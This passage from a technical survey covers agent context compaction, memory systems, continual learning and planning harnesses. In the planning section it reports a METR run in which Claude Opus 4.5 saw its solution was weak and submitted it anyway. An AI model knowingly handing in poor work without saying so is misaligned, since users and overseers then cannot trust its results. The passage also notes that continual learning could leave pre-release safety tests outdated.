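A summary can keep the main points of old material in much less space. In Codex, compaction starts when the history passes a threshold somewhat below the window size. The harness sends the whole conversation to the model with a fixed instruction to summarize it, and the summary replaces the conversation. The next compaction summarizes text that includes the previous summary, so anything omitted the first time is usually lost permanently. Codex displays a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

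Harnesses often keep the full transcript on disk, but rebuilding the summary from it for every request would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 costs $13, and that writing the summary alone takes about 26 minutes.

The agent can no longer use information that the summary omits, which can include rules the user set at the start. Chen and colleagues attribute about 90% of the compaction failures in their coding and search runs to omissions. In one case, an agent had partly verified one of three candidate answers. The summary listed only the other two as awaiting verification, and the agent never returned to the first, which was correct. Other summaries changed the task. One user wanted calls to a function removed from one file but kept in another. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove them everywhere,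 and the agent broke the code.

Fixed schedules also interrupt work at bad moments. Li and colleagues followed a small Qwen model through 12 scheduled summaries on competition mathematics. Its answer switched between right and wrong 2,495 times after a summary, and 1,009 of those switches (40.4%) were from right to wrong. Skipping the summary whenever the current answer was right would have raised accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%. No working harness can apply that rule, since it requires the answer key, but the gap indicates how much bad timing lowers accuracy. A similar problem may explain why NanoHarness's score dropped when Hu and colleagues added compression.

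#### Letting the model choose when to summarize

Li and colleagues built SelfCompact, a harness that lets the model decide when to compress its context. At regular intervals, the harness adds a short checklist to the input and asks the model whether to compress or continue. The checklist lists a finished subtask or work converging on an answer as reasons to compress, and being stuck or in the middle of a derivation as reasons not to. The model must support its decision with quotes from its own history. If it chooses to compress, it writes a summary and continues from there.

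On three sets of search questions, the smaller model GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 36.6% with its full history ($0.13 per question), 41.5% with summaries at a fixed threshold ($0.05) and 46.4% with SelfCompact ($0.07). Without the checklist, it scored 41.0%, no better than with the fixed threshold. The models in this study could summarize well enough but needed help judging when to do it. If a model summarizes at the wrong time, for instance because it wrongly treats a subtask as closed, the summary still loses the same things as a scheduled one.

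Xia and colleagues tried nearly the opposite rule, triggering a summary whenever half of the last ten turns showed the model struggling. Averaged over their three benchmarks, this did no better than summarizing once the context reached a set length. Finishing a subtask may be a better signal for when to summarize than lack of progress, but neither study compared the two directly.

#### Files and separate contexts

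A harness can also move bulky material, such as a long test log, into a file and leave only a pointer in the context. This preserves the full text, but the agent fails if it doesn't recognize that it needs the file, which is likely when the pointer is only "output saved to log 14". Reading the file also takes another call and puts some of the text back into the window.

Giving a subtask its own context keeps its details out of the main history from the start. In the version Xia and colleagues tested, the main agent calls a subagent like a tool, and the subagent returns only a summary of its result. The main agent loses everything the subagent saw but didn't report, which matters when a later step raises a question that the original assignment didn't cover. This method was the best for Qwen3.5, and it also raised GLM-5.0's score on BrowseComp from 44.6% to 60.0%. For the weaker GLM-4.7, it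 had the lowest average score of the seven methods across the three benchmarks. A model that can't divide up a task and write good assignments may gain more from automatic trimming.

### How much a summary can preserve

However good the model is, a summary of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ different values. If more than $2^b$ histories are possible, at least two of them must lead to the same summary. An agent that has only the summary cannot tell which of the two happened. If a later question has a different correct answer for each history, the agent cannot answer reliably in both cases.

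A short summary can be enough if the later question is known in advance. Suppose a history settles 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts. A 900-bit summary cannot distinguish all $2^{1000}$ possible histories, but one bit is enough if the only later question is whether test 17 passed. Compaction therefore depends on guessing what the agent will need before the agent knows.

Tirmazi and colleagues make this precise by comparing compaction to one-way communication, a standard problem in theoretical computer science. Alice knows the history and sends Bob a single message. Bob receives a question and has to answer it from the message alone. Their main theorem is that the shortest summary that answers a given set of questions within a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that would let Bob do so. The proof is short because the summarizer does Alice's job and the model that reads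 the summary does Bob's. Decades of results about one-way communication therefore apply to summaries too.

One such result concerns an agent that records which software packages a project uses and must later check them against a list of vulnerable ones. That list could name any package, so the agent's summary must identify every package the project uses. For $N$ packages with names of $m$ bits, this takes at least $N(m - \log_2 N)$ bits. With 1,000 packages and 64-bit names, that is about 54,000 bits, compared with 64,000 for the plain list, so summarizing saves at most about 16%. A harness would do better to keep the package list in a file, where the agent can look up names when the question arises. The theorem doesn't apply to that setup because it covers only agents that answer from the summary alone.

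Another theorem compares free summaries with methods that only select which items to keep. Suppose there are $n$ possible items, each $\log_2 n$ bits long, and the agent must remember exactly which ones occurred. A free summary can use one bit per possible item, or $n$ bits in total, while a selection method needs up to $n\log_2 n$ bits. With 1,024 possible items, the summary takes 1,024 bits and the selection takes up to 10,240. This is a worst case, and the theory doesn't establish how often real tasks resemble it.

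These results set a minimum size for a summary but don't show that a language model can write or read one that efficient. Tirmazi and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's compaction service, using Opus 4.8 and the list of 15,000 addresses. The instructions said that the model would later be asked only whether particular addresses were on the list. After compaction, the model answered 50.5% to 55.5% of the questions wrong in three runs, no better than guessing. Its summaries described general features of the list, such as its many phishing sites.

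The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, less than one bit per address. At that length, even a perfect method would be wrong about a quarter of the time, and a Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this job, about a third. The test shows that a model can fail to preserve the right information even when it has the questions in advance, though few agents need to memorize 15,000 arbitrary strings.

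### Errors that summaries introduce

A summary can also add things that never happened. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps as well as facts. The summary then mixes what the tools returned with the summarizing model's own plans, and the agent cannot tell them apart afterwards.

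Min and Chen examined the summaries that one such system, OpenClaw, produced on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. GPT-5.6 Luna attempted each task three times. A judge model checked whether 26,881 summary entries were supported by the tool outputs or the previous summary. It found no support for 67.7% of the listed open tasks, compared with 3.4% of exact identifiers, such as names and numbers. These shares are upper bounds, because the judge tends to reject entries that do have support.

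They then traced failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. Of 44 failures, they set aside nine from a scenario with a faulty reference solution. In 29 of the remaining 35, the failing action carried out a specific summary entry. The earlier tool outputs supported only four of these entries, contradicted three, and gave no support for the other 22. In one task, a user asked the agent to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded the next step as sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

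The count of 29 doesn't show that the entries caused all these failures, since successful runs also follow unsupported entries. Unsupported entries were correct almost as often as supported ones (90.6% and 92.2%). Language models did the annotation, and the 35 failures come from only ten scenarios. The findings don't contradict the 90% share of omissions in *Slipstream*, because the two studies looked for different things. Tracing an action to an entry finds errors stated in the summary but is likely to miss facts the summary left out. The movie error includes both kinds of error, because the summary added a plan and dropped a condition.

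### Repairing summaries

Removing unsupported entries provides stronger evidence that they do harm. In Min and Chen's method, the judge scores each entry after every compaction, and entries without a source are deleted while the rest stay unchanged. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in all three attempts on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Summary | Summary after pruning |
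|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

Pruning improved scores in all four settings, by 2.1 to 8.9 points, and cost less than $0.002 per task, but keeping the full history still worked better in three of them. The tasks were short enough to fit in the window and the researchers forced compaction early, so the comparison is weak evidence about runs that could not continue without compaction. Pruning is also safer here than it would be in a long conversation, because the single task instruction stays in the context throughout.

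Pruning by a judge cannot restore missing information, so omissions need a different remedy. Chen and colleagues let the agent continue with its full history while another model call writes the summary. A judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts and plans that the agent used in those extra steps, and the harness repairs the summary if it doesn't. This partly addresses the problem of not knowing what information the agent will need later, because the extra steps reveal some of it before the summary replaces the full history. The agent takes an average of only 2.1 extra steps in search and 3.7 in coding, but at least 88% of compaction errors first appeared within that window.

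On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the success rate of a 9B Qwen model from 22.0% to 30.8% when compaction started at 6,000 tokens. Gains on BrowseComp were smaller, between 1.3 and 4.6 points. Running the summary in parallel without the check saved time but hardly changed accuracy, so the gain came from the check. The compaction thresholds in the coding tests, 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, are far below those in commercial harnesses, and the benefit may be smaller when compaction happens less often.

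Sometimes the needed information is still in the context window but no longer affects what the agent does. The agent may retry a command that has already failed. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, added a second model that keeps notes on requirements, facts and failed attempts, and decides at regular intervals whether to insert a reminder. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some of that gain may come from the stronger model's help, since the gain was 2.4 points when Opus 4.6 filled both roles.

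### Training models to compact their own context

Most of these remedies leave the model unchanged, but developers now also train models to work with compaction. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduces the company's first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction, and reports that it stays coherent over millions of tokens in one task. When the window fills, the system summarizes the important parts of the session and discards the rest, according to The Decoder.

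Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model with reinforcement learning in which the model writes summaries of its own context (Cassano and Rush, *Training Composer for longer horizons*). Each attempt at a task can then be much longer than the context window, so the model can learn from tasks that take hundreds of actions. The final reward also depends on the summaries, because a summary that drops something essential makes failure more likely.

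Cursor compared trained summaries with an elaborate prompt for compaction. According to daily.dev, the trained summaries halved the error from compaction and used a fifth of the tokens. An early version of Composer 2 took 170 turns to compile the game Doom for a different type of processor, and several times it reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000.

Researchers can also train a model to divide its work. Semenov and Dorofeev describe one such method, Context-Folding, in which the model opens a separate context for a subtask and returns a short result. Rewarding only the final answer did not teach this well, so the method's developers added penalties, for instance when the model let its main history pass half of its limit without splitting off a subtask. The trained agent kept its main history near 8,000 tokens while processing more than 100,000 in total. Such training cannot increase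 how much information a summary of a given length can hold, but it can help the model guess which details the rest of the task will require. The model is likely to guess worse on tasks unlike those in training.

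## Memory between tasks: stored records and learning in the weights

Compaction helps an agent continue one task, but the next task starts with an empty context window. To use what it learned in earlier tasks, the agent needs either records stored outside the model, which the harness loads when they seem relevant, or a change to the model's weights. Commercial agents rely largely on records, because developers freeze a model's weights before release. When Claude appears to remember a user, it is only looking up notes in a separate database, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

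A harness could instead put every past session into the context window, but this would cause the same overflow, cost and context rot as a single long task. Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026) add in *Agent Memory* that models are especially likely to miss facts in the middle of a long input.

### How an external memory works

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, describe a memory system as four operations, $\langle R, S, Q, U \rangle$:

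1. Representation and storage ($R$) determines the form of a record, such as a sentence, a node in a graph or a row in a database.
2. Extraction ($S$) turns conversations and tool outputs into records. It can keep the raw text or have a model rewrite it as short facts.
3. Retrieval ($Q$) selects the records that go into the current input. A common method turns the question and every record into lists of numbers called embeddings, then returns the records whose embeddings are closest to the question's.
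4. Maintenance ($U$) handles corrections, merges duplicates and deletes records.

Suppose a user tells a coding agent in March that the test database is on port 5432. Extraction reduces the conversation to "The test database uses port 5432", and the system stores that sentence with its embedding. In May the team moves the database to port 5433, and the user mentions this while asking for something else. In June the agent has to run the tests and searches its memory for the port.

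An error at any stage can leave the agent using the old port. During extraction, the model may treat the remark in May as an aside and record nothing. During maintenance, a system such as Mem0 has a model decide whether each new fact should add to, update or delete the stored records. If the model chooses to add, both ports stay in the store. During retrieval, both sentences then match the question almost equally well, and closeness in meaning doesn't show which is newer. If the old port came up in five conversations and the new one in only one, the top five results may all be out of date.

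The agent can still choose the wrong port even when it has both records. In some of the failures that *Use and Disuse* (2026) inspected, the system had lost the update while consolidating its records. In others, it had kept the evidence but answered with the obsolete value. Slow writing to memory is another cause. Omri and colleagues point out that when sessions arrive faster than the system can process them, it must either delay the answer or use stale memory.

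Overwriting the old port would cause problems if someone later asked which port the March build used, or if the remark in May turned out to be a mistake. *MemConflict* (2026) therefore tests whether a memory is current, factually correct and applicable to the situation. Zep, which stores facts as links in a graph, marks the old link as invalid but keeps it with its dates. To do this, it must first detect that the two facts conflict.

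A system that accepts changes too readily will adopt false corrections, while one that resists them will keep stale facts. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) treats conflicting memories as one case of this trade-off. Training on generated examples of misleading memories may help. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) reports that it made models better at telling such memories from valid updates.

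### Events, facts and procedures

The kind of record determines what counts as a correction. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes events, facts and procedures, similar to CoALA's episodic, semantic and procedural memory. "On 4 May the tests failed because the database had moved" is an event, "The test database uses port 5433" is a fact, and "start the database, load the sample data, then run the tests" is a procedure.

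An accurate record of an event stays true, although it may become irrelevant. A stored fact can become outdated, so the system needs to track which value is current. A procedure can stop working when a tool changes, and often the agent can detect this only by running the procedure. Rewriting all three as short, undated sentences loses when the event happened and may lose the order of the procedure's steps.

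### A comparison of memory systems

Zhou and colleagues tested 12 memory systems on 11 datasets, along with two baselines. One baseline, long context, puts the history directly into the prompt. The other retrieves chunks of raw text by their embeddings. No system was best at everything:

- On LongMemEval, whose questions draw on many past sessions, Zep had the highest accuracy according to a judge model, at 48.0%.
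- On LoCoMo, which asks about long conversations, MemOS had the most exact matches, at 11.5%.
- On DB-Bench, where the agent carries out database operations, long context had the most exact matches (48.2%), but MemoChat completed the most tasks (55.4%).

Two of the researchers, Zhiyu Li and Feiyu Xiong, also helped to create MemOS.

The table covers the eight systems for which the study also measured cost. "After an update" is the percentage of LongMemEval questions about changed facts whose answers contained the correct text. "Quality" averages six scores from LoCoMo and LongMemEval, each rescaled so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 100. The time includes each question's share of the time spent building the memory.

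| System | Form of the records | After an update | Quality | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | Graph of dated facts | 44.4 | Above 84 | 155.1 |
| Cognee | Graph of entities and relations | 37.8 | Above 84 | 116.5 |
| MemoryOS | Segments, with little-used ones dropped | 35.6 | 82.0 | 28.6 |
| MemTree | Tree of summaries | 31.1 | 63.5 | 15.9 |
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 26.7 | 57.7 | 17.9 |
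| LightMem | Dated log | 15.6 | 48.3 | 3.7 |
| Mem0 | Separate facts | 15.6 | 21.4 | 35.9 |
| MemoChat | Topic summaries kept in the prompt | 8.9 | 28.0 | 15.4 |

Both baselines scored 20.0% on the changed facts, and five of the 11 memory systems in that test did worse. The systems that record relations between facts did best. All the percentages in that column are multiples of 1/45, so the test probably had only 45 questions. If so, Zep beat Cognee by three answers. The gap between Zep and Mem0 is much more reliable evidence.

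The high-quality systems took a long time to run, but slower systems weren't always better. MemoryOS came close to Zep's quality in less than a fifth of the time, while Mem0 took longer than MemoryOS and scored far lower. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the running time to how much of the store changes when a record is added. Adding a fact to MemTree changes only one path through the tree, whereas other systems reorganize large parts of their memory.

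They also changed one operation at a time and kept the rest of the system fixed. LightMem scored 38.9 on LoCoMo when it stored the user's exact words and 15.6 when it stored a summary of each session. On LongMemEval the scores were 26.0 and 11.7. Deleting only filler words hardly affected the LoCoMo score (38.6) but lowered the LongMemEval score to 10.7. These results come from a single system, but they fit the losses from compaction within a task. They suggest keeping the original text and filtering it at retrieval, when the question is known.

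Retrieval has a similar trade-off between precision and completeness. SimpleMem ranked the needed evidence first for 39.0% of questions, more often than any other system. A-MEM, whose notes link to each other, ranked it in the top ten for 85.9%. Links matter most when an answer depends on remarks from several sessions.

### MINTEval: facts that keep changing

*MINTEval* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested memory on a harder case than a single correction, using histories with an average of 86 updates and 138,800 tokens. The histories come from simple stories about people and objects, long dialogues, revisions of Wikipedia articles, and changes to code repositories. Some of the 15,600 questions are about the latest value, and some are about an earlier one, such as the team listed in an article two edits ago. Others require counting, ordering or combining several updates.

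Seven systems averaged 27.9% overall, with averages of 47.5% on questions about the latest value, 21.0% on questions about earlier values and 26.5% on questions that combine several updates. The table shows overall scores and four of the more detailed results for the six systems that used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to answer.

| System | Overall | Wikipedia, latest | Wikipedia, earlier | Code, latest | Code, earlier |
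|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 21.0 | 23.3 | 14.5 | 82.0 | 27.1 |
| Retrieval by embedding | 29.5 | 36.7 | 30.2 | 81.5 | 30.1 |
| HippoRAG (retrieval through a graph) | 32.3 | 37.9 | 31.1 | 81.9 | 30.6 |
| AtomMem | 22.1 | 16.9 | 15.7 | 40.8 | 19.0 |
| Mem-α | 28.0 | 49.9 | 20.6 | 71.7 | 4.8 |
| MemAgent | 33.4 | 54.2 | 28.8 | 82.3 | 24.0 |

The last three systems rewrite the history into a managed memory. All three did worse than plain retrieval on earlier values, both for Wikipedia and for code. The seventh system, SimpleMem, scored 30.3% with a Gemini model. It often lost the link between a fact and the revision it came from, so it couldn't find the contents of "Revision 53".

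MemAgent ranked first, but it builds its memory for a particular question, whereas AtomMem and Mem-α build one memory for all questions. An agent storing notes for future tasks doesn't yet know the questions, so MemAgent's score probably overstates how well its method would work between tasks.

Lee and colleagues traced errors on the Wikipedia questions for four systems. The retrieved text or memory contained the necessary evidence in only 58.3% of cases, and wrong answers despite the evidence lowered accuracy by another 25.2 percentage points. One reason for the missing or confusing evidence is that memory systems tend to add records instead of revising them. Insertions made up 87.6% of AtomMem's operations and 65.9% of Mem-α's. Rewriting memory more often doesn't necessarily help, since MemAgent generally did better when it processed the history in larger chunks and so changed its memory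 less often. Explicit dates in the history and the question improved results.

Full context scored low partly because the experiment limited Qwen to 65,000 tokens, while the Wikipedia histories averaged 195,000 and the dialogues 274,000. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which could take a million tokens, full context improved by 55.7%, compared with an average of 1.7% for the retrieval and memory systems. If the 55.7% is a relative gain on the overall average, full context would score about 33%, level with MemAgent. Because the model and the context window changed together, their separate effects are unknown.

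### When a memory system makes things worse

Long context works well when the history fits in the window and exact wording or order matters. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, only MemOS had more exact matches than long context on LoCoMo's questions about time (8.9% against 8.1%). In the shortest group of LongBench, a set of questions on long documents, long context scored 42.6 and SimpleMem 35.2. In the medium group, long context fell to 19.0 and SimpleMem only to 34.9. Raw text therefore loses its advantage once the input contains enough distracting material.

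Carrying information between tasks helps little when the tasks are unrelated, as in Semenov and Dorofeev's single long session. A weak model can also do worse with an elaborate memory, as the 9B model sometimes did in the courier simulation. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues describe tests in which reliability fell as records from unrelated sessions accumulated, long before the store was full.

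### Why new training can erase old abilities

An agent that stored knowledge in its weights would not have to search for the right record. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys earlier abilities. Researchers first saw it in small networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that it is worse in larger language models.

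It happens because a network uses the same weights for many abilities. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights after the original training, when the loss on the old tasks, $L_{\text{old}}$, is near a minimum. If new training changes weight $i$ by $\delta_i$, then, ignoring interactions between weights,

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta^* + \delta) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\delta_i^2,$$

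where $F_i$ measures how much the old tasks depend on weight $i$. Changing a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the old loss if $F_i$ is 100, but only 0.005 if $F_i$ is 1. Ordinary training on new data takes no account of $F_i$, so it may make large changes to exactly the weights that the old abilities need.

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the remedies into three families:

- Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, so that damage to old abilities also raises the training loss.
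- Regularization discourages changes to important weights. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, adds a penalty proportional to $\sum_i F_i\,\delta_i^2$ to the new loss.
- Added capacity puts new knowledge into new weights and leaves the old ones alone.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to add capacity. It keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product $BA$ is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA with a rank of 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Developers can remove $BA$ to recover the original model. LoRA works for small adjustments, but according to Transformer it cannot handle larger changes in skill.

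A sparse update changes only a small share of the existing weights, so most of the terms in the sum above are zero. It can still do damage if the weights it changes have a large $F_i$, and if it changes too few weights, the model may not learn the new material. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that reinforcement learning tends to produce sparse updates on its own because it changes only what affects the outcome.

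Patel favours a related method called on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, the model with the whole session in its context acts as a teacher. A copy without that context attempts a task, and training moves the copy's probability for each token closer to the teacher's. The copy learns to act as if it remembered the session, without memorizing the transcript. The method needs no checker for the final result, and it gives feedback on every token instead of one reward per attempt. It can only pass on what the teacher learned in context, including any mistakes.

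Google has tried changing the architecture. Titans adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning extends the idea to parts that update at different speeds. Its prototype, Hope, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, beat standard transformers on language modelling and common-sense questions. IBM's Gabe Goodhart says the results do not solve forgetting. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the model probably just forgets "a little bit less". The tests didn't examine whether Hope could learn new skills in real settings.

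Some researchers consider forgetting a smaller obstacle. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* likewise argues that the field has focused on the wrong problems. A model that forgot nothing would still have to learn from the small amount of data from one job.

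### The dispute over continual learning

Continual learning means gaining knowledge and skills over time without losing earlier ones. Patel (2025) argued that its absence is a central limit on language models. In his view, people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice, whereas a model starts each session with the same abilities. He compared instructions in a prompt to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. He had also seen Claude Code reverse a hard-won optimization after compaction because the summary left out the reason for it. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

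Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that this kind of learning doesn't matter for the current path of AI progress. He expects scaled-up systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special algorithm. A model already adapts within a session, as Patel acknowledges, so longer context windows and better retrieval could extend that adaptation to months of work.

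A more specific version of this argument relies on notes. After each task, the agent writes a few reminders that the harness always loads, and longer documentation to open when needed. If reminders can take up half of a million-token context window and grow by 2,000 tokens a day, the space lasts 250 days. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can condense the existing notes. Developers can also train note-taking directly by rewarding notes that help later runs succeed.

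Patel accepts that models learn quickly in context but doubts that this can replace learning in the weights. One objection is the amount of memory that context requires. He calculates that Llama 3 70B uses 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, about 35 million times as much as it stores per token of training data, so a million tokens would take about 320 gigabytes. He also objects that compression into weights may itself help a learner generalize, while a full record of every observation may not. Finally, he repeats a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may do worse on long inputs because they were trained on shorter ones.

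In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added the example of a biology researcher who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a particular kind of immune cell, given how one laboratory prepares its slides. A developer could train a model to do this, but building a training process for every such task in every workplace would cost too much. Patel agrees that for common tools such as browsers, teaching a skill once, before release, is cheaper than having each copy learn it, but thinks that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to the company.

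The benchmark results give this side some support, since current memory systems often lose the history of a fact or return the wrong version. But they are weak evidence about the limits of notes. The memory managers for AtomMem, Mem-α and MemAgent have only 4 to 14 billion parameters, and a frontier model trained to keep notes could do much better. Cursor's success in training a model to write summaries suggests that such training works within a task. The benchmarks also consist mostly of questions about stored text. Notes suit that kind of knowledge and are easier to inspect and correct than weights. The case for notes is less certain for skills that come from practice, as in Patel's saxophone and slide examples.

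In a comment on Patel's first essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned the claim for a different reason. He argued that software engineering agents in mid-2025 failed mostly because they were confused or bad at taking actions, not because they couldn't learn on the job. He also saw no difference in kind between human learning and reinforcement learning. In his view, both people and models notice whether something went well and adjust, but models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example.

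Others expect models to learn in their weights soon. Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent research has brought continual learning closer than people assume. Someone who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, gave even odds of a solution by the end of 2028, reasoning that AI systems will speed up AI research. Patel found it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover the missing learning algorithm.

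His expectations have since moved closer to this group's. By December 2025 he expected laboratories to release early versions in 2026, with human-level learning another five to ten years away. In his later essay he describes how the process might look at the end of 2027, with an agent working with someone for a week, the person approving the result, and the developer distilling what the agent learned into the base model.

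The clearest success so far, Cursor Tab, is much narrower. This model suggests code edits and keeps learning from more than 400 million requests a day, but it learns only which edits users in general accept. Patel had not yet seen a deployed model learn different things for different users, because a single session gives too little data for ordinary training. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes a startup, Engram, that is attempting something close to this by training a team's knowledge into a model's weights. If such attempts succeed, safety tests done before release might no longer apply to a model that has changed since.

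## Planning and reasoning

An agent uses its memory of what has happened to plan what to do next. Planning involves breaking a goal into subgoals, predicting what each action will do, and revising the plan when something unexpected happens. An agent moving an online shop to a new server, for example, might divide the work into copying the files, copying the database and redirecting customers. It should predict that the new server will lack any orders placed after the database is copied, and so pause orders first. If the copy fails because the disk is full, it should free some space before redirecting anyone. An agent can be good at one of these three parts of planning and bad at another.

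Automated planning, an older field of AI, gives the jobs exact definitions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, define a planning task as

$$\Pi = \langle S, A, \gamma, s_0, G \rangle,$$

where $S$ is the set of possible states, $A$ the set of actions, $s_0$ the initial state and $G$ the set of goal states. The function $\gamma(s, a)$ gives the state that results from action $a$ in state $s$, and has no value if the action is impossible there. A plan $a_1, \ldots, a_T$ is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes, with $s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t)$, and the final state $s_T$ is in $G$. Subgoals are states on the way to $G$, and prediction means working out $\gamma$. The agent has to revise its plan when the state it observes differs from the one it predicted.

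Researchers usually write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the available actions, with the conditions and effects of each, and a task file describes the initial state and the goal. Classical planners are programs that read these files and search for a valid plan. Another program can then check the plan.

### Planning designs in the harness

#### Written task lists

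The simplest design is a to-do list that the model writes and updates, like the one that gave NanoHarness a small gain. Claude Code and Codex prompt their models to keep such a list on long tasks. The list records subgoals but doesn't predict outcomes, and the model has to revise it.

An agent can stick to its plan for too long. In February 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, described a run in which Claude Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, wrote a four-step plan to find a solution. The model didn't recognise that its solution was weak until step 4, and then submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. METR's tentative explanation is that the model tends to tick items off and avoid reopening them. One run doesn't show how common the problem is, but it suggests that a plan should include a test of the result and a point at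 which to abandon the approach.

#### A separate planner and executor

A harness can also use separate model calls for planning and acting. The planner receives the goal and writes the steps. The executor uses the tools to carry out one step at a time and reports back briefly, and the planner revises the remaining steps. This keeps raw tool output away from the planner. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) hypothesizes that a single model attends less to overall constraints, such as a trip's budget, as tool output accumulates.

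Sompalle (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning from Action*, compared a single GPT-4o agent with a version split into planner, executor and memory. The single agent scored slightly higher on planning, 4.77 out of 10 against 4.63. As the number of distractors rose from 6 to 25, the single agent's running time grew from 71 to 231 seconds, while the split version's grew from 189 to 260. Sompalle recommends separate roles under heavy load, but the single agent was still faster at the heaviest load tested. The experiment used an old model and only 15 tasks per configuration, so it gives little reason to prefer either design.

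#### Search over alternative actions

Search designs compare several possibilities before committing to one. In Tree of Thoughts, the model proposes several ways to continue a partial plan and rates them. The harness keeps the best and repeats the process. METR's Triframe harness uses a similar method to choose each action. One model call gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and further calls rate the proposals. The harness then executes the highest-rated action.

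Search can catch a bad action before the agent takes it, but only if its ratings of candidate actions are accurate. When the same model proposes and rates the actions, it may make the same mistake in both steps. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as asking for a plan directly, and lowered the success rate of three of the four models.

#### Formal planners and critics

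A language model can instead hand the search to a classical planner. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes LLM+P as the template for this approach. In LLM+P, the model writes the PDDL task file, the planner finds a plan, and a final step translates the plan back into ordinary language. This works only if PDDL can express the problem, the planner can solve it, and the model has translated it correctly.

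Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed a different division of labour. In LLM-Modulo, the language model writes the plan and external critics test it:

1. The model proposes a complete plan.
2. The harness, often with the model's help, converts the plan into the format each critic needs.
3. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether every action is possible and whether the cost is within budget. Soft critics assess style and preferences, and may themselves be language models.
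4. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
5. The loop ends when all the hard critics accept the plan or the harness reaches its limit. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) allows ten rounds for planning a trip.

Any plan that passes the hard critics is correct by their rules, however unreliable the model is. But the loop isn't guaranteed to find such a plan, because the critics can only test what the model proposes. Kambhampati and colleagues report that feedback from a plan checker raised success to 82% within 15 rounds in Blocksworld, a standard test in which an agent rearranges stacks of blocks, moving one at a time and only if nothing is on top of it. In Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but misleading names for the actions and objects, success reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan.

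Researchers don't always distinguish between the two designs. *SokoBench* (2026) uses the name LLM-Modulo for a system in which the model writes only the task file and a classical planner finds the plan. That system was considerably slower than letting the model reason by itself.

### How training moved planning into the model

In a survey of agent reasoning, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) write an agent's policy as a product of thinking and acting:

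$$\pi_\theta(z_t, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi_{\text{reason}}(z_t \mid h_t)\,\pi_{\text{exec}}(a_t \mid h_t, z_t).$$

Given the history $h_t$, the model produces a reasoning trace $z_t$ and then an action $a_t$. Tree of Thoughts leaves the weights $\theta$ fixed and has the harness search over possible traces. Reinforcement learning changes $\theta$ so that the model produces better traces without this search.

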